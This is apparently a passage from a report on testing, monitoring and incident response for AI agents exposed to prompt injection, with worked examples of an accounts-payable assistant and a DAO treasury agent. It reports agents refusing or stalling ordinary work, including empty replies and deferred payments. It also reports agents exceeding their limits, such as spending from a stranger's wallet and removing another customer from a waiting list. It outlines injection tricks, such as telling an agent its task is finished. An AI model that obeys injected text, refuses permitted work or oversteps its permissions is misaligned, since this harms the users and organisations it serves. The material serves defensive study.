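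One alternative is to estimate what a successful attack would cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, does this for jailbreaks, which are attempts by a user to make a model break its safety rules. FAR.AI found no reliable, general-purpose jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, and costs varied more than a hundredfold across the four models it tested. Those prices don't apply to prompt injection, but the approach would suit the DAO. An attack that costs $14,000 to develop isn't worthwhile if it can steal at most $5,000 and the attacker can't reuse it elsewhere.

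### Passing for the wrong reasons

A deployment can also score well because the test was too familiar. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) introduced the ART benchmark, on which attacks succeeded against every agent at rates near 100%. By 2026 Anthropic had stopped reporting ART results because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Other tests confirm that some of that progress is real, but a high score on an old, public set of attacks no longer shows whether an agent is safe or has only learned those attacks.

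Collecting more attacks to train on doesn't necessarily make a model safer. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers in Canada, China and Sweden attacked a small model with two automated tools, then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks. One tool had found 7,132 attacks and the other 4,282. Against three unfamiliar attacks, the copy trained on the larger collection failed up to 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

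That comparison covered only 40 tasks, chosen because the original model was weak on them, but three of the four setups the researchers tried gave the same pattern. They think the tools kept reusing a trick that worked, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished, so thousands of rewordings taught the model about only a few techniques. A team should therefore count techniques as well as attacks, and keep some techniques out of training and filter tuning so it can test with them later.

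A defense can also block attacks in a way that keeps the agent from doing its work. In the same study, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than the researchers' own method in one test, but the agent using it finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks. The filter threw away every document it flagged, including the data the agent needed.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that an agent can refuse anything suspicious and still score well on common benchmarks, because their tasks seldom require it to act on what it reads. A test in which the accounts-payable assistant only summarises invoices would miss both the risk of acting on them and the disruption caused by refusing to.

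*Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, with its default instructions, had an attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that separately checks the user's task and the attacker's goal. The researchers read the records and found that the model had often put off financial actions when a request lacked details. Because this inaction could hide failures, they changed the model's instructions to say that it had enough information to act.

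The security vendor Reco found that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had nearly identical safety scores in its tests, although Fable returned an empty reply 61% of the time and Opus 1%. An empty reply is safe, but a supplier asking when an invoice will be paid would get no answer, so staff might switch off the protection.

For every run, the team should record whether the attack succeeded, whether the agent finished the real task, and whether it read the hostile text. If a search never retrieved the planted email, for example, the run should not count as a success for the defence. The team should also run each task without an attack to see how much the protections interfere with ordinary work.

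### Testing again after a change

A test result applies only to the model version and settings tested. In a study of attacks spread over several messages, Cisco found that turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the attack success rate by almost 45 percentage points. An administrator who turned reasoning off to save money could lose that improvement without changing any security setting. Newer models aren't always safer. On FrontierBreach, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 50.0%, while the earlier Kimi K3 scored 31.4%.

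The team should repeat its tests whenever the model, its instructions, a tool or a permission changes. A short set of tests can run automatically before each release, including one for every rule that must never disappear, such as Bankr's block on Grok. Before larger changes, such as a new payment tool, the team should run the full set and give a skilled person several days to invent new attacks. If an outside company hosts the model and can update it without notice, the team should also run the short set on a schedule.

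Testers should store each result with the exact model version, settings, instructions, tool descriptions and attacks, as in the hacking benchmark. Otherwise, if the attack success rate rises from 2% to 6%, they can't tell whether the agent got worse or the attacks got better.

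## Detecting, stopping and recovering from an incident

Testing can lower the chance of a successful attack but can't rule one out, so staff also need a way to work out what an agent did and why. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) points out that a model may respond differently to the same input, so staff can't rely on running the agent again. The agent's own explanation is also weak evidence, so the company has to start recording the evidence it needs before an incident happens.

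### What to record

Suppose the manufacturer kept the original design, in which the accounts-payable assistant can edit bank details. A supplier phones to ask why it hasn't received its money. The clerk finds that the supplier's account number changed seven working days ago and that a payment has since gone to the new account. To trace the change to the text that caused it, an investigator needs these records, linked by one identifier for the task:

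| Record | What it should contain in this case |
|---|---|
| Inputs and their sources | The email and attachments, the verified sender, and any supplier records the software retrieved |
| Versions | The exact model, standing instructions and tool descriptions in use |
| Model output | The raw text the model produced, including its tool calls |
| Tool results | The old and new account numbers, and the time of the change |
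| Credential | The token the assistant used, and the person it was acting for, if any |
| Policy decision | The rule that allowed the edit, and the facts the rule relied on |
| Approval | Who released the payment, when, and what the screen showed them |

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends recording most of these. The old account number is easy to leave out. Without it, staff can see that the assistant changed the record but may not know how to restore it.

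The reference monitor should write this log, because the agent must not be able to alter it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. They also recommend checking agents' reports against independent system logs. Mail server and database logs may show an action that the agent's own record leaves out.

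After an incident, many companies will find that their software never saved the model's prompts and outputs. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting records from running software, makes recording prompts, outputs and standing instructions optional. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* warns that prompts and outputs are likely to contain sensitive information. A company that keeps the default settings could learn which model ran and how many tokens it used, but not what the model read, such as the text of an email. Microsoft advises organisations to decide before an incident how to balance privacy against the need to investigate.

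Companies also have to decide how long to keep their records. In IBM's 2026 breach study, organisations took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026). OpenAI took three months to discover that its research model had spent from a stranger's test wallet. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would often have nothing left to examine.

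### A second store of secrets

A complete log of the assistant's work would contain every bank account number and negotiated price that passed through the model, as well as any password that somebody pasted into an email. The supplier database may restrict who can see each record, but anyone who can read the log can see every record it contains.

Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) describes how much stored chat logs can reveal. In February 2026, CodeWall tested an autonomous hacking agent on Lilli, the internal assistant used by consultants at McKinsey. The agent got into Lilli's database through SQL injection in under two hours and could read 46.5 million chat messages in plain text and 728,000 confidential files. McKinsey reported no evidence that anyone had reached client data beyond this test. In March, a researcher found three Sears Home Services databases that had no password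 and held 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings.

Neither case required anyone to manipulate a model. CodeWall's agent could also have rewritten 95 of the standing instructions that control how Lilli answers, so companies should keep a history of such instructions where the live system can't change it.

The manufacturer can reduce the danger by splitting the log in two. One part would hold identifiers, tool names, policy decisions and times, which staff can search every day. The other would hold the full text in encrypted form, which only named investigators could read. Where the mail archive already keeps an email, the log can store a reference to it and a hash that would reveal any later change to the email. Software can remove passwords before saving the text, but an overly broad filter might also remove part of the attacker's instruction.

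A short retention period for the full text limits what a thief can steal, but it may also destroy evidence. ComplexDiscovery notes that prompts, model outputs and agents' logs can be records that a company has to keep for a lawsuit. The legal team should therefore help set the period and be able to suspend deletion.

### Noticing in time

Microsoft warns that a company without suitable alerts may first learn about an incident from customers or social media. The manufacturer could set alerts for every change of bank details, every action the monitor blocks, and any invented price that appears outside the company. The DAO could set them for every payment, every new token approval, and any difference between the agent's report and the blockchain.

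Agents can act faster than people can read alerts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. A false alarm would do little harm in either hypothetical deployment, because suppliers can wait an hour for a reply and a treasury with fixed targets can miss a trade. Both deployments can therefore pause their agents on fairly weak evidence.

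### Responding for the accounts-payable assistant

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends copying the evidence before containing the incident, while the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre puts stopping the harm first and says containment should be reversible. The manufacturer can satisfy both by suspending the assistant without resetting it. Resetting the assistant's memory, which the Coalition also lists as a containment measure, could destroy the best evidence of the attack.

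While one person suspends the assistant, another should call the bank to try to recover the payment. The team can then work in this order:

1. Stop the agent. The monitor refuses all tool calls, and the clerk stops releasing drafts. Switching to read-only tools, which the Isle of Man centre offers as an alternative, would not be enough if the assistant's answers could still load outside images. The team then copies the memory, instructions and search index.
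2. Revoke its credentials. These include the tokens for the mailbox, the database and the invoice-reading tool, along with any refresh tokens. Someone then tries the old tokens to confirm that they no longer work. If the assistant could read other passwords, the team replaces those too.
3. Find and remove the hostile text. The investigator starts with the tool call that changed the account number and works back to the email in the model's input. The next step is to search for copies in attachments, supplier records and other agents' inboxes. Staff should move the text to a closed archive, because deleting it would destroy evidence. They also have to rebuild the search index, which can keep passages from a document after the original has gone.
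4. Check memory. Hostile text can delete memories as well as add them, so looking for suspicious entries is not enough. The team compares the memory with a copy from before the email arrived, then restores that copy.
5. Undo the changes. At the volumes assumed earlier, the assistant would have made about 67 edits to supplier records and 330 draft payments in seven working days. Restoring the whole database would also erase genuine changes, so staff check the edits one by one against the old values in the log. They confirm bank details using phone numbers that predate the incident.
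6. Trace what left. The team searches outgoing emails and web requests for supplier data, and asks the model's provider for records of any requests made from its servers. Where records are missing, it should assume that anything in the model's input may have leaked.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends trying to reproduce the attack before putting a system back into use. The manufacturer could do this on its test copy. It could then restart the assistant with permission only to draft payments, and gradually restore the other permissions.

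The manufacturer can restore its own records, but it can't make a competitor forget a negotiated price or withdraw an email that a customer has already read. It may also be unable to reverse changes in other organisations' systems. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites an August news report about an assistant that booked gym classes for its user earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't put them back, which the user's own backups couldn't have fixed.

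### Responding for the treasury agent

The DAO has less time to respond. Immunefi's *How to Run a War Room*, a guide from a crypto security vendor, argues that speed matters more than certainty once evidence of an attack is credible, because a false alarm causes some inconvenience while a slow response can cost millions. Security Alliance's *SEAL 911* provides a checklist and a way to reach a small group of trusted security researchers through Telegram. In its sample timeline, the contracts are paused 35 minutes after the first alert. Under the limits in the earlier example, a manipulated agent could pay out at most $20,000 in that time.

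| Action, in order | Who can do it | What could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent and cancel its session key | Any member, if the contract allows it | The agent's machine may hold other keys |
| Pause the contracts | Whoever has the power to pause them | Some contracts have no administrator |
| Revoke token approvals | The wallet's owners | The attacker may use an approval first |
| Move the remaining funds | The wallet's owners | The DAO's own delay on new payees |
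| Ask for a freeze on stolen tokens | Token issuers and exchanges | They may want a court order |

Immunefi notes that nobody can pause a contract that has no administrator, so the DAO should find out before an incident which contracts it can stop. It can build a pause into its own smart account, but it can't pause someone else's exchange.

Gathering signatures takes time, particularly at night. *SFC Incident Response*, a checklist for crypto teams, includes an item on keeping emergency transactions signed in advance. Signing in advance is useful but risky. Thieves robbed the trading platform Drift using transactions that members of its security council had signed earlier. Transactions signed in advance should therefore only be able to pause the contracts.

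Cancelling the session key doesn't cancel approvals that the agent has already granted, so the owners have to submit another transaction to revoke them.

Whether to move the funds depends on what the attacker controls. If a forum post misled the agent, cancelling the session key is enough, and moving $5 million in a hurry would risk mistakes. If someone may have stolen an owner's key, the owners have to replace it or move the funds. The 48-hour delay on new payees and owners would hold up either step. Members should therefore create an emergency wallet, with its keys on separate devices, and approve its address before they need it.

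The DAO should also ask the websites that display blockchain records to label the thief's addresses and warn the bridges and lenders that the thief might use next, as the Security Alliance recommends. The responders need to keep a shared record of which transactions moved which funds, because issuers, exchanges and police will ask for it.

Token issuers follow different practices on freezing assets. *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift* (Kubinec, 2026) reports that the Drift thieves converted the stolen funds into Circle's stablecoin, USDC, before moving them off the Solana blockchain. Customers criticised Circle for not freezing the funds. The company says it freezes assets only when courts or law enforcement direct it to. ICIJ's *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say* reports that New York prosecutors have told US senators that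 Circle refused their requests when they had no court order. A transfer can take seconds, so a court order may come too late.

Tether sometimes freezes tokens based on its own monitoring, without waiting for a police request, according to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide from the law firm EMM Legal. A thief can still exchange Tether's coin for another token, as the Drift thieves did, so holding it doesn't necessarily make a DAO safer. The same guide warns that a freeze can also affect legitimate businesses, including company treasuries.

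The DAO then has to clean up the agent's inputs and memory, much as the manufacturer does. It can hide a forum post, but nobody can delete a token's name or a recorded vote from the blockchain, so the DAO has to change the software so that the agent never reads the on-chain text. Only then should it issue a new session key.

The DAO can't reverse a settled payment or a bad trade, and it can't make a stolen key secret again. It can recover money only if a thief returns it, an issuer or exchange freezes it in time, or somebody else agrees to cover the loss.

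### What IBM's breach study found

IBM's latest annual study of data breach costs covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). The average breach cost $4.99 million. More than 20% of the organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications, compared with 13% in the previous year's report (IBM, 2025).

The most common causes were in the systems around the model. Compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins accounted for 27%, and badly configured cloud services for another 27%. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of the organisations with AI-related breaches lacked proper access controls for their AI. It puts the average loss at $5.89 million for prompt injection and $6.07 million for model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers.

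IBM's headline finding is that one in four malicious breaches involved attackers who used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware. These breaches cost an average of $6 million. A company could suffer such an attack even if it used no language models.

The study can't show how likely a company is to suffer an AI-related breach, because every organisation in it had already suffered a breach of some kind. The Ponemon Institute, which did the research for IBM, chose the organisations by judgement, not at random, and estimated their costs without using financial records, according to ComplexDiscovery. It draws a new sample each year, so some of the rise from 13% may be due to the change in participants. The findings also favour security products that IBM sells.

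The average costs of particular attacks warrant the most caution. ComplexDiscovery reports that 21% of organisations, or about 126, had AI-related breaches. If the 27% figures are shares of that group, even the most common causes affected only about 34 organisations each, so a few very expensive cases could considerably change the average for prompt injection.

In the study, 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked access controls on AI models and data, but so did roughly 60% of all organisations, which makes the first figure less striking. The gap is consistent with access controls helping, but organisations that use them may also be more careful in other ways. The study better supports checking the ordinary security around a model than putting any particular figure in a budget.

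### Who answers for the loss

The unpaid supplier has a contract with the manufacturer, not with the model's developer, so its claim starts with the manufacturer. The manufacturer can pass the cost on only if its own contracts or the law allow it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, and to assign responsibility for an agent's errors. The guidance is not legally binding, but following it prevents an internal dispute over responsibility while the company is still losing money.

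The Coalition for Secure AI proposes dividing responsibility between providers and customers. Model developers, agent developers and hosting companies would be responsible for the model's basic robustness, its built-in safeguards and the security of the service. Customers would be responsible for what they put into the model, filtering in their own applications, compliance and detecting incidents. Under this division, EchoLeak was Microsoft's responsibility, because customers had no setting that would have prevented it. A manufacturer that gave its assistant unnecessary permission to edit bank details would be responsible for that as the customer.

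Responsibility will be harder to divide in many cases. In the PocketOS deletion, for example, the customer and its hosting company both made mistakes, and other companies supplied the agent and the model. If a system has several agents, incomplete logs may also fail to show which one made the mistake. The manufacturer should therefore agree in its contracts how soon each supplier must report an incident, which logs it must hand over, and how much it will pay if its product takes an action the manufacturer had forbidden.

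Contract terms can also give a company a power without a duty to use it. CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets* reports that Circle's terms let it block addresses and freeze USDC that it decides, "in its sole discretion", may be tied to illegal activity. The terms don't require Circle to trace where users' tokens came from. A DAO that loses USDC can ask for a freeze, but it would probably struggle to show that Circle had promised one.

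A DAO may also have no legal form. It is then unclear who can sign a contract, hire a lawyer or apply for a court order on its behalf, and someone who suffers a loss may sue individual members or developers instead. Some courts may treat the members as partners who are personally liable. A DAO with $5 million should get legal advice on setting up an entity and decide who can act for it in an emergency.

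Victims of crypto thefts often depend on what a company chooses to pay. Bankr promised to repay its users. Kubinec reports that Tether gave Drift $127.5 million in loans and grants after Drift lost $285 million, and that Drift would add some of its own revenue. Tether had a commercial incentive to help, since Drift agreed to use Tether's stablecoin after reopening, but few victims can expect a rescuer with that incentive.

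### Whom to notify

The duty to report an incident depends on the data, the industry and the country. The Coalition for Secure AI lists the main European laws as the GDPR for personal data, NIS2 for critical infrastructure and DORA for financial institutions, all with strict deadlines. Every US state has its own breach notification law, and other rules cover health and financial data. The manufacturer's lawyers should put the current deadlines in the response plan, because staff may have to send a first notice before they have finished tracing which data leaked.

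A price list leaked from the manufacturer might not count as personal data, but the bank details of a supplier who trades under her own name probably would. The manufacturer's contracts with suppliers may require it to report a leak of confidential prices even where no law does.

The EU's AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. According to ComplexDiscovery, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives an earlier date, presenting 2026 as the year such reporting becomes a practical reality. An assistant that matches invoices is unlikely to count as high-risk. The older laws on personal data and essential services still apply, whether or not a language model caused the breach.
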